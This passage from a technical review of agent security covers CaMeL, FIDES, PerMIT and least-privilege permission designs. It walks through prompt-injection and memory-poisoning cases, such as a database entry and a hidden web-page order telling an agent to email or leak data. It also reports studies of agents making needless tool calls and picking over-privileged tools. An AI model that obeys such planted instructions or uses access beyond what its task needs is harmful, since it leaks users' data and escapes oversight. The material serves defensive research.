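|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without help, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading this as immunity, because attackers who adapt to a model do better than the fixed attacks in a benchmark.

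When each agent ran CaMeL, every attack that still succeeded crossed from one agent to another. In a demonstration, a user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. The database contained an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The instruction didn't affect the orchestrator's plan, but the orchestrator pasted the summary, which included the instruction, into its request to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and wrote a program that sent both the Slack message and the email.

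Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that if users can ask agents to pass results to one another, any hierarchy of two or more agents with an untrusted tool has this weakness, even when each agent is secure on its own. Their fix is essentially the same as a parameterised query. It gives each agent one channel for a fixed instruction and another for values that the receiving planner never reads.

Shared memory is the same kind of boundary, though Peters-Gill and colleagues leave it to later work. If the web reader saves a line and the planner later receives it as an instruction, the line has gained authority just by being stored. A CaMeL-style assistant therefore needs to treat retrieved records as untrusted unless their stored labels justify more trust. *PerMIT* points out that the version that failed earlier memory-poisoning tests trusted everything in memory.

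On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL, which fixes the plan in advance, reduced the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. The separate channels reduced it by a further 3.2 points on average. Most failures occurred because the planner wrote the program before seeing the data. If the supplier's page gives only a link to a new timetable, an ordinary agent follows the link, but CaMeL can do so only if the program already provides for it. Some programs also continued with the wrong data after another agent had substituted a nearby date range for the one requested.

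CaMeL did worse in other tests. *PerMIT* cites AgentDyn, a benchmark of changing tasks, on which the CaMeL configurations completed nothing useful. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that filter text or adjust the prompt, partly because it has to generate whole programs.

An attacker can still influence which branch the program takes. If the program pays the invoice when the goods have arrived and queries it otherwise, an attacker can trigger payment with a false delivery notice. This doesn't count as a violation because both branches were in the plan. The interpreter can also miss a dependency. Suppose a program sets `urgent` to false and changes it to true only if a web page mentions a delay. If the page doesn't mention one, `urgent` stays false and keeps its trusted label, even though its value depended on the page.

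### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design in which the planner chooses each step after seeing the result of the previous one. FIDES attaches secrecy and trust labels to every message and value, and combines these labels in the same way that a summary's label combines the labels of its sources. The harness then applies two main rules. A consequential action must come from a trusted context, and every recipient of a piece of information must be permitted to read it.

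With labels alone, one saved web page would make the whole context untrusted and prevent most useful work. FIDES therefore stores any result that would lower the context's trust in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to a tool without reading its contents, or query a quarantined model about them.

For example, Bob asks the assistant to book a meeting if the supplier announces a delay. The planner receives the page as a variable and queries the quarantined model for a yes or no. The answer is untrusted, but it carries only one bit, so a policy may let the planner act on it. A hostile page can cause a needless meeting, but one bit is too little to carry an instruction to send out the budget.

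Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an older model. The percentages are averages over the four settings without an attack, and the attack counts exclude cases that the benchmark scored incorrectly.

| Planner | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy checks | 84% | 152 |
| Basic, with policy checks | 42% | 0 |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 61% | 21 |
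| FIDES, with policy checks | 50% | 0 |

Hiding results in variables stopped most attacks, but 21 got through because the planner could still read a variable and follow the instructions in it. The policy checks stopped those 21. The variables mainly helped the planner complete more tasks. The checks halved the basic planner's success rate, and FIDES recovered 8 percentage points of that loss. With o1, a reasoning model that handled variables better, the advantage doubled to 16 points.

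Many of the remaining failures were intentional. In several banking tasks, the agent must read a bill and follow its instructions, such as making a payment. The harness cannot distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one, since in both cases an untrusted file determines where the money goes. Improving the planner will not fix this, because the missing information is whether Alice recognises the bill.

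Costa and colleagues prove that the design can enforce explicit secrecy, which means that secret data never flows directly into a place where an outsider can read it. The sequence of actions can still reveal information about a secret. If the assistant searches for crane hire only when the installation budget exceeds €50,000, anyone who sees the search learns that the budget is above that amount. Preventing this would mean forbidding almost every publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

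The policy can also approve an action based on a guess. In one banking task, the user wanted the password changed if a transaction looked suspicious. The planner classified a transaction as suspicious because the amount was large, without reading the hidden description, and changed the password. The context was still trusted, so every check passed. The benchmark counted the task as a success, but the same reasoning would have led the planner to change the password after an unusually large rent payment.

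### PerMIT

*PerMIT* (October 2026) asks a person about the cases that labels can't settle. Its planner can use stored values without reading them. When Alice asks it to pay the supplier, a quarantined reader searches the untrusted records for an account number, and the planner receives an opaque handle such as `h3`. A failed search returns the same kind of handle, so a stranger can't signal to the planner by adding or removing records.

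The planner then calls the payment tool with `h3` as the account. This call triggers *PerMIT*'s confirmation step, which shows Alice the digits, their source, and her original request. If she accepts, the tool receives exactly those digits, and the planner may reuse the trusted copy with the payment tool. Sending the number by email through another protected tool would need a new confirmation.

The main test was Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which a hostile email is stored in the agent's memory in one session and is meant to make the agent send out private data in a later one. Each cell below gives a usefulness score out of 100, followed by the attack success rate. The usefulness score is the harmonic mean of scores for seven abilities, so a zero on any one of them makes the whole score zero.

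| Memory and defence | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM-5 | Kimi-K2.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search, no defence | 82 / 0% | 67 / 10% | 54 / 80% | 99 / 20% |
| Ordinary search, strict label policy | 0 / 0% | 0 / 0% | 0 / 0% | 0 / 0% |
| *PerMIT*, every request accepted | 96 / 0% | 91 / 10% | 90 / 10% | 86 / 0% |
| *PerMIT*, perfect decisions | 96 / 0% | 91 / 0% | 90 / 0% | 86 / 0% |
| *PerMIT*, the model decides | 90 / 0% | 87 / 0% | 89 / 0% | 79 / 0% |

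*PerMIT* scored higher than undefended search with three of the four models, but the experiment can't show whether confirmation improved memory, because *PerMIT* also uses a more elaborate reader. The row for perfect decisions assumes an ideal user. Nobody measured how real people decide or how long they take, and the number of confirmations could be a heavy load. When three of the models checked their own requests, there were 107 to 116 confirmations in 120 harmless checks. Across all four models, self-checking wrongly refused 9% to 14% of harmless requests.

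There are two theorems. Under the first, every argument that reaches a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or an exact value that the user confirmed for that tool. The second compares two runs, $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$, with the same typed input, the same random choices and the same schedule, but different untrusted memories:

$$DT(\rho_1) = DT(\rho_2) \implies B(\rho_1) = B(\rho_2)$$

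$DT$ is everything the harness displayed for review, together with the decisions, and $B$ is the planner's observable behaviour. If the displays and decisions are the same, so is the behaviour. A poisoned record can therefore influence the planner only through something displayed on the screen, where the reviewer has a chance to catch it.

Lean, a program that checks proofs, has verified both theorems for the single-user core and for runs of any length. The proofs for requests that handle many items at once are partly on paper. These proofs do not establish that a company's harness matches the mathematical model, or that the person at the screen will make good decisions.

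The first theorem's guarantee is also too weak for payments, because a confirmation in *PerMIT* applies to a value and a tool, regardless of the task, the date or the other arguments. Suppose Alice confirms Carol's account number for a €500 payment in May. In June she types "Pay the supplier's €40,000 invoice", and the planner mixes up two similar records and puts Carol's account in the call. The payment goes through without another confirmation, because Alice typed the amount and had already confirmed the account for this tool.

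An approval that covers the complete payment and expires after one use would catch this mistake. TMA-NM, the memory design that ties authority to a record's origin, works that way. It requires a new confirmation for every consequential action that relies on untrusted memory, including routine ones that Alice will soon approve without reading. For the project assistant, single-use approval makes sense for payments, because mistakes are expensive and there are only a few payments each week, but a confirmed phone number can be reused without asking again.

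## Choosing the smallest set of permissions

CaMeL, FIDES and *PerMIT* enforce permissions, but somebody still has to choose them. Under the principle of least privilege, that person should grant only what the job needs. This is hard to judge when the job is described in a sentence and the planner works out the steps as it goes.

Least privilege works well when someone can know a job's needs in advance, those needs are narrow, and the job can recover from a refusal. Suppose the assistant lists the coming week's deliveries every Friday. That job meets all three conditions. If Alice also asks the assistant to find out why the installation keeps getting delayed, the investigation may not meet any of them.

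The list needs the delivery dates in the team notes, as it did last week. The investigation might lead the planner from the team notes to the supplier's site and then to the contract, but nobody can know that in advance. *OverAct* (2026) tested how agents behave when a request is this open-ended. It gave seven models the same jobs in three wordings, from precise to vague, and each job needed the same tools in every wording. The models used almost no other tools when the request was precise, but went well beyond the necessary ones when it was vague. On average, they made about 0.7 unnecessary tool calls per job.

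If any project record might explain the delay, even the smallest sufficient set of permissions must let the planner read nearly all project records. But the investigation doesn't require changing them, so the company can give the planner broad read access on Alice's behalf and limit its write access to one report.

With the Friday list, a wrong refusal does little harm. The list comes out empty, Bob complains, and the administrator corrects the permission. Saltzer and Schroeder had this kind of case in mind when they argued that people soon notice a mistaken refusal. In the investigation, a wrong refusal may go unnoticed. A planner that can't read the contract may blame the supplier for a delay that the contract allows, and its report will still look complete. The harness should therefore tell Alice that it refused some of the searches.

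*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that agents often pick a more powerful tool than a job needs, and that some switch to one after a temporary error. Six of the 11 agents did this in more than 30% of cases, according to Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026). *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) found that labels showing each tool's privilege reduce the problem, but warns that an agent may make fewer risky calls only because it has abandoned the task.

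### Fixed permissions for each component

In the simplest method, an administrator gives each component a permanent set of permissions. The administrator can err, usually by granting too much, because the set has to cover the component's most demanding job. Parkinson and colleagues describe a programming assistant connected to the code-hosting service GitHub. One common type of access token lets it use about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, in every repository its user can reach. It needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository.

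Sometimes a component has more permissions than it needs even though nobody chose to grant them. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) examined agents whose plugins inherit all of the agent's permissions, so a plugin that needs one configuration file can read every file the agent can reach.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) estimated how much fixed limits help, using 600 written tasks from an invented company with six departments and 15 permissions, weighted by risk. Limiting each agent to its department's permissions removed 27.9% of the weighted exposure of granting everything. Further limiting it to the permissions a model predicted for each task raised the reduction to 84.4%.

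Fixed permissions are still useful in the investigation as an outer limit. The administrator can review them once, without time pressure, and nothing the planner reads can change them.

### Permissions that expire with the task

Cloudflare, a company that sells network and security services, published a design for task-based permissions in August 2026. In *The Agent Access Model*, Silverlock explains that somebody first writes a template for each type of task. When a task starts, the system grants only what the template, the user's own permissions and the agent's permissions all allow, subject to any further policy from the data's owner. The credential for these permissions expires no later than the task. The agent can't add to these permissions, so if it needs more, somebody has to authorise a new task.

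The ceiling can also shrink while the task runs. In Silverlock's example, a nightly finance job has ten minutes to fetch a report from a payment processor, compare it with two ledgers and post a summary in a fixed format. The job is also allowed to contact the processor's support desk. The report counts as protected data, so the harness withholds it until every checkpoint has closed the routes to the processor and its support desk. The agent then reads a memo in one ledger containing an instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The harness refuses because the current ceiling no longer allows support cases.

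The template's author may list too many permissions or too few. Whoever classifies the data can also make mistakes, and if nobody marks the report as protected, the routes stay open. The design therefore compares templates with records of past runs and proposes changes for a person to review. The records need careful reading because an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine, and an unused permission may be there for a rare emergency. Approved changes apply only to future tasks. Silverlock supports the design with reasoning but gives no test results.

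When a permission expires, the planner still has what it learned while using it. Parkinson and colleagues propose that an agent lease extra permissions at a price that rises with their power, and that each session keep a record of the sensitive or untrusted material it has touched, even after the lease ends. They assume that the system discards the session's memory along with its context, but the project assistant keeps its memory. If the planner saves Alice's budget on Monday, a new session on Tuesday can start with a clean record and then retrieve the budget, so the label on the stored memory has to preserve the restriction. Cloudflare's design similarly checks any restored memory before a task starts and restricts the task if it can't classify that memory.

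### Permissions requested from a person

Alice could instead approve or deny each new permission when the planner requests it. She understands the investigation better than a template's author does, but she may approve requests without reading them. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. That rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of the prompts are probably for safe commands.

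A test with dangerous commands is better evidence. According to the website Hyrax, testers in one run by Anthropic stopped only 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier stopped 89% of the same commands. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was making the classifier the default at the time, but the gap is very large. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans they see, so it may be better to ask Alice once about the plan than 50 times about its steps.

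Poorly worded prompts make the problem worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80, users had allowed actions without any prompt, and 31 involved prompts that showed a command but not its effect. "Allow search of store 2?" has the same flaw, whereas "Let the planner read your note about Carol's rate?" tells Alice what she would be allowing.

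Rules written in advance don't necessarily solve this. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money. This group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action individually. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through. The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but people still had to make most of the hard decisions when the prompts appeared.

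A refusal can also be ambiguous. If Alice won't let the planner open the contract, she may object to that search or to any use of the contract's terms. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Their paper, *Let the Agent Do It?*, recommends that tools let users distinguish these two refusals. It also advises against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since fatigue could explain them.

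### Permissions drafted by a model

A model can read Alice's sentence and draft the permissions before the planner starts. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) turns each draft into rules about tools and their arguments, such as allowing messages only to Alice. Ordinary code then blocks any tool call that no rule allows.

The first draft will often be too narrow for an investigation, so the model can propose changes as the planner learns more. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls allowed by the current policy $P$, the system applies a proposed policy $P'$ automatically only if

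$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

A solver, a program that evaluates logical formulas, makes this comparison. Suppose Alice's investigation starts with permission to search the team notes, and one of them mentions the contract. Adding the contract is an expansion, so it needs approval. Then limiting the search to the contract's section on delays is a narrowing, so it takes effect at once. A hostile note can lead the model to propose an expansion, but the solver still classifies it as an expansion, so it still needs approval.

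On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks, Progent with GPT-4o reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% with little loss of usefulness. In this test, the system approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. The first draft alone reduced the rate to 2.5%, so most of the protection came from rules written before the agent had read anything untrusted. When a person reviewed the drafts, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so Alice should be able to give each one more attention.

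Models that draft permissions still grant some that a task doesn't need and withhold some that it does. On Noyan's 100 test tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 granted something unnecessary in 42% and withheld something necessary in 11%. A much smaller model trained for the job granted something unnecessary in 23% and withheld something necessary in 21%. Some of the 84.4% reduction in exposure therefore came from withholding permissions that the tasks needed. Noyan's standard for deployment, set beforehand, required among other things that a model withhold necessary permissions in fewer than 10% of tasks. Neither model met the standard at any setting.

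*Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which leading models omitted permissions that a job needed while granting others that were sensitive or unused. Making a model stricter or more generous doesn't fix both errors. Some mistakes are also hard to see in the finished rules. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) reports that when a model wrote rules in one step, 62.5% of the rules meant to forbid something were wrong, and 60% of the rules that depended on ownership omitted the ownership condition. For example, a rule for "the assigned nurse" became a rule for every nurse. In the project assistant, the same mistake would turn "Alice may read her private notes" into "team members may read private notes".

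Models do better when the question is more specific. *SkillScope* (2026) used a model to judge whether a particular action exceeded what a particular task needed, with precision and recall both around 93%. Training can also help. In one example in *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), an untrained model asked a helper to study two satellite images and gave it access to the whole image directory and three tools. The trained model granted access to only the two images, a file describing them and one tool, and the task still succeeded.

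*Beyond OAuth* (2026) requires more detail in the request. Its system derives permissions from the task's text and blocks sensitive calls if the text is too vague. For example, it might block "Pay the supplier" until the task names the account and the amount. That suits payments, but Alice can't name the records that explain the delay until the investigation has found them.

### AC4A's hierarchies

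Progent's rules refer to tools, so a record that three tools can reach needs three rules. *AC4A* instead attaches each permission to a resource, such as the record, so one permission covers every way of reaching it, including through a web page in a browser.

Each application arranges its resources as a tree and defines its own operations. The team notes could have a branch for each month, divided into a branch for each day. A permission consists of a place in the tree and an operation, such as `Store(team)::Month(June)` with `read`. It covers everything below that place. A question mark stands for any value.

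When the planner makes a request, the application's code works out what the request needs. For each operation, the system then subtracts the granted resources $H_1, \dots, H_n$ from the needed ones:

$$\text{Remaining} = \text{Need} \setminus (H_1 \cup \dots \cup H_n)$$

The system allows a request only if the agent's permissions cover all of it. If the planner tries to search June and July with permission only for June, the system refuses, and its dashboard shows Alice that permission for July is missing. She can have the agent ask her for the permission, look for another way to do the task, or propose a permission for her approval. A fourth mode grants whatever the agent turns out to need, but *AC4A* describes this mode as not secure.

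The researchers evaluated the mechanism with two demonstrations: a game of noughts and crosses, and a flight booking that used a calendar, a travel site and a payment wallet. An agent with permission to read the June calendar could not read July's or add an event in June. It could search for flights but could not book one until the user gave permission. The researchers triggered the forbidden requests deliberately and reported no success rates, attacks or user tests. The demonstrations show that the mechanism can work on real sites, but not how often application developers will describe their resources correctly.

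That is a serious concern because the system trusts those descriptions. If the description of a search lists only June but the search also returns July, the system will allow it. Permissions also last until somebody removes them. A permission on a branch covers whatever people add there later, so a grant on the team notes in May would include a folder of pay reviews created there in June.

### Privilege separation

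A component that reads hostile text and also holds valuable permissions is dangerous, however carefully someone chooses those permissions. Operating systems deal with this by splitting such programs in two. The standard example is OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. As *Parallax* (2026) explains, it has a privileged monitor and an unprivileged process that communicate through a narrow channel. The unprivileged process handles messages from strangers. An attacker who exploits a bug in it controls a process that can only send requests to the monitor.

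*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) applies this to agents by letting the part that reads untrusted documents propose actions but not carry them out. In the project assistant, the web reader is the unprivileged process and the harness is the monitor. The planner shouldn't be the monitor, because text can steer the planner too.

The web reader should therefore read pages in its own context, and the harness should pass the planner only short answers of a fixed type, such as a date, a number or a choice from a list. If Bob wants a summary of a page, the harness can show him the web reader's text without adding it to the planner's context. CaMeL's quarantined model works similarly.

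The planner then can't respond to anything that doesn't fit the expected type. If, according to the supplier's page, the delivery date depends on a permit, a request for a date returns nothing useful, and information about the permit may never reach the planner. CaMeL's fixed plans have the same weakness, and *Twin Agent* (2026) describes it as a general limit of strict separation unless the system allows some restricted feedback.

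### The completed table

The project assistant's table can now have an entry in every cell. "Create" permits adding records but not changing or deleting existing ones, and "write" permits all three.

| | Standing instructions | Alice's private notes | Team notes | Saved web results | Audit log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Read, to follow them | Read and create, to answer Alice and remember what she asks it to | Read and create, to answer the team and save agreed facts | None | None |
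| Web reader | None | None | None | Read and create, to look up old pages and save new ones | None |
| Summariser | None | Read and create, to condense her notes for her | Read and create, to condense them for the team | None | None |
| Human administrator | Read and write, to maintain company policy | None | Read and write, to correct or remove notes | Read and write, to verify or delete pages | Read, to investigate incidents |

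This makes 18 of the 40 possible grants, 10 to read and 8 to write, counting "create" as writing. The three automated components hold 11 of these grants, and none of the three can edit or delete a record.

The planner no longer has permission to append to the audit log. The harness checks every request, so it can write the entries. Silverlock recommends this because hostile text can influence a model's account of its own actions. Having the harness write the log also solves the earlier problem of logging what the planner does for Carol.

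The summariser's row still covers both Alice's notes and the team notes, which makes a leak possible. To prevent it, the harness must give each summariser run access to only one of the two stores. The permission is then issued per task, within a fixed limit.

In each run, the planner's row likewise includes only permissions that the person it is serving also has. The rules about viewers, sources and labels still apply.

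### One poisoned page under two tables

Suppose Bob asks when the supplier will deliver. The web reader finds a page with a false date, 28 May, and a hidden instruction to include the installation budget in every request for a quote. The table compares an assistant in which every component holds all its possible permissions with one that has only the 18 permissions.

| Step | All 40 grants | The 18 grants |
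|---|---|---|
| Web reader opens the page | It can copy the order into the standing instructions | It can only save the page with the other web results |
| Planner answers Bob | It can read the whole page, including the order | It receives "28 May" |
| Summariser runs overnight | It can copy the page into the team notes | It can't read the page |
| Alice requests a quote a week later | The planner loads the order as company policy and may send the budget | The planner loads the original instructions |
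| Administrator investigates | The planner may have deleted the log entries | The log shows the visit, and the administrator deletes the page |

The restricted table keeps the order away from the planner, but it doesn't correct the date. Bob still hears 28 May, and if he tells the assistant to remember it, the false date enters the team notes under his name. Until the administrator deletes the page, it can also mislead the web reader when somebody else asks about deliveries. The page can also lead the web reader to other hostile sites, whose operators may learn from its requests what Bob wanted to know.

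The table covers only memory. The planner's permission to send messages is separate, and Alice's runs can still read her budget. If she pastes the hostile page into her own question, the planner will have both the page's instruction and the budget in its context, and only the checks on outgoing messages can then prevent a leak.

### The price of isolation

Separation makes the assistant repeat some work. The planner has to call the web reader again each time Bob has a follow-up question about the supplier's page. If the company also divided the saved pages by user, Alice's session would fetch pages that Bob's had already saved. In Collaborative Memory's experiments, sharing memory between users cut calls to knowledge bases by up to 61%, which suggests how many extra calls separation could cause.

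The assistant also fails to recall some of what it has stored. The summariser can't include web results in the team notes, so a public warning about the supplier may remain in a store that nobody thinks to search. Because Alice's notes and the team notes have separate summaries, no summary can connect a problem she noticed with one that Bob recorded.

Some evidence suggests that dividing work among agents can have only a small effect on task completion and security. Shi and colleagues ran the AgentDojo tasks with a coordinator and six specialised agents. Before they added Progent, this setup completed slightly fewer tasks than a single agent, and slightly fewer attacks on it succeeded. They attribute both effects to the isolation between agents.

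AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls* lists five possible boundaries for dividing memory: session, user, customer organisation, agent and group. A path such as `/support-agent/{actorId}/preferences` gives each user a separate area, and cloud permissions limit which paths an agent can reach, so a request fails if the model constructs the wrong path. AWS accepts sharing that somebody has designed and authorised, such as a product guide that every support agent reads, and objects only to sharing by default.

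By that standard, the project assistant needn't divide its saved web pages by user, because anyone may read a public page. It should keep those pages separate from the team notes, because the pages are untrusted. Alice's notes should be hidden from Bob and Carol, who may not see them, but needn't be separated by trust, because the planner can trust them. Dividing every store along all five boundaries would make useful memories inaccessible without blocking any more harmful routes.

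Shared conversations remain harder. Silverlock suggests that an agent serving a whole team either work separately for each person or use only information that everyone on the team may see, though he accepts that both options make the agent less useful. He doesn't think anyone can yet build a complete solution.

### Whether a permission can leak

The 18 grants describe the assistant's permissions at one moment. If components can pass permissions on, the administrator also needs to know whether the web reader could ever obtain a permission that it lacks in the table. Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) that no procedure can answer this question for every possible set of rules.

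Their model has an access matrix and a finite list of commands. Each command checks whether certain rights are in certain cells and, if they are, changes the matrix. A command can add or remove a right, or create or delete a requester or an object. For example, a command might let the owner of a note give anyone else permission to read it. A right leaks if some sequence of commands can put it in a cell that didn't contain it before. The analysis has to leave out people trusted to make grants, such as the administrator, because otherwise it would always find that they could leak any right.

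The proof uses the matrix to imitate a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer with an unlimited tape. Each square of tape becomes a requester, and rights in the matrix record the symbols, the order of the squares, and the machine's position and state. Each command carries out one step of the machine, creating a new requester when it needs more tape. A final command leaks the right if the machine stops. A procedure that could always detect leaks could therefore determine whether any Turing machine will stop, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

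Despite this result, someone can still prove that a particular system is safe, and some restricted kinds of system have a general procedure for deciding whether they are safe. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman gave one for systems in which each command makes a single change to the matrix. The question is also decidable if no command can create requesters or objects, because the matrix then has finitely many possible states. In 1977, Richard Lipton and Lawrence Snyder showed that for the take-grant model, which has a few fixed rules for passing on rights, the time needed to answer it grows in proportion to the size of the system.

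The project assistant's table has a fixed size of 40 possible grants, 18 of which are already present. If its rules could only add grants, and only on the basis of grants already present, a program could apply them repeatedly until nothing changed. It would finish after at most 22 additions.

Issuing permissions per task complicates this, because each run is a new requester. One solution is to start every run with a subset of its parent's permissions and never let it gain more, so that no run can hold a permission its original ancestor lacked. Cloudflare's ceilings follow this pattern. *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents, has a related rule that an agent may issue grants to its children but never to itself. That rule alone isn't enough, because a child with wider permissions could read a record and send the text back to its parent.

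Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman's question is about whether rights can leak, but information can leak even when no right does. Separate permissions can also combine in unintended ways, as the summariser's access to both sets of notes shows. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes checking for such combinations across a company's agents before they run, to find the ones that need an approval step or narrower permissions. For the project assistant, that check would flag the summariser's row, and the administrator would have to confirm that the harness keeps the summariser's runs apart.
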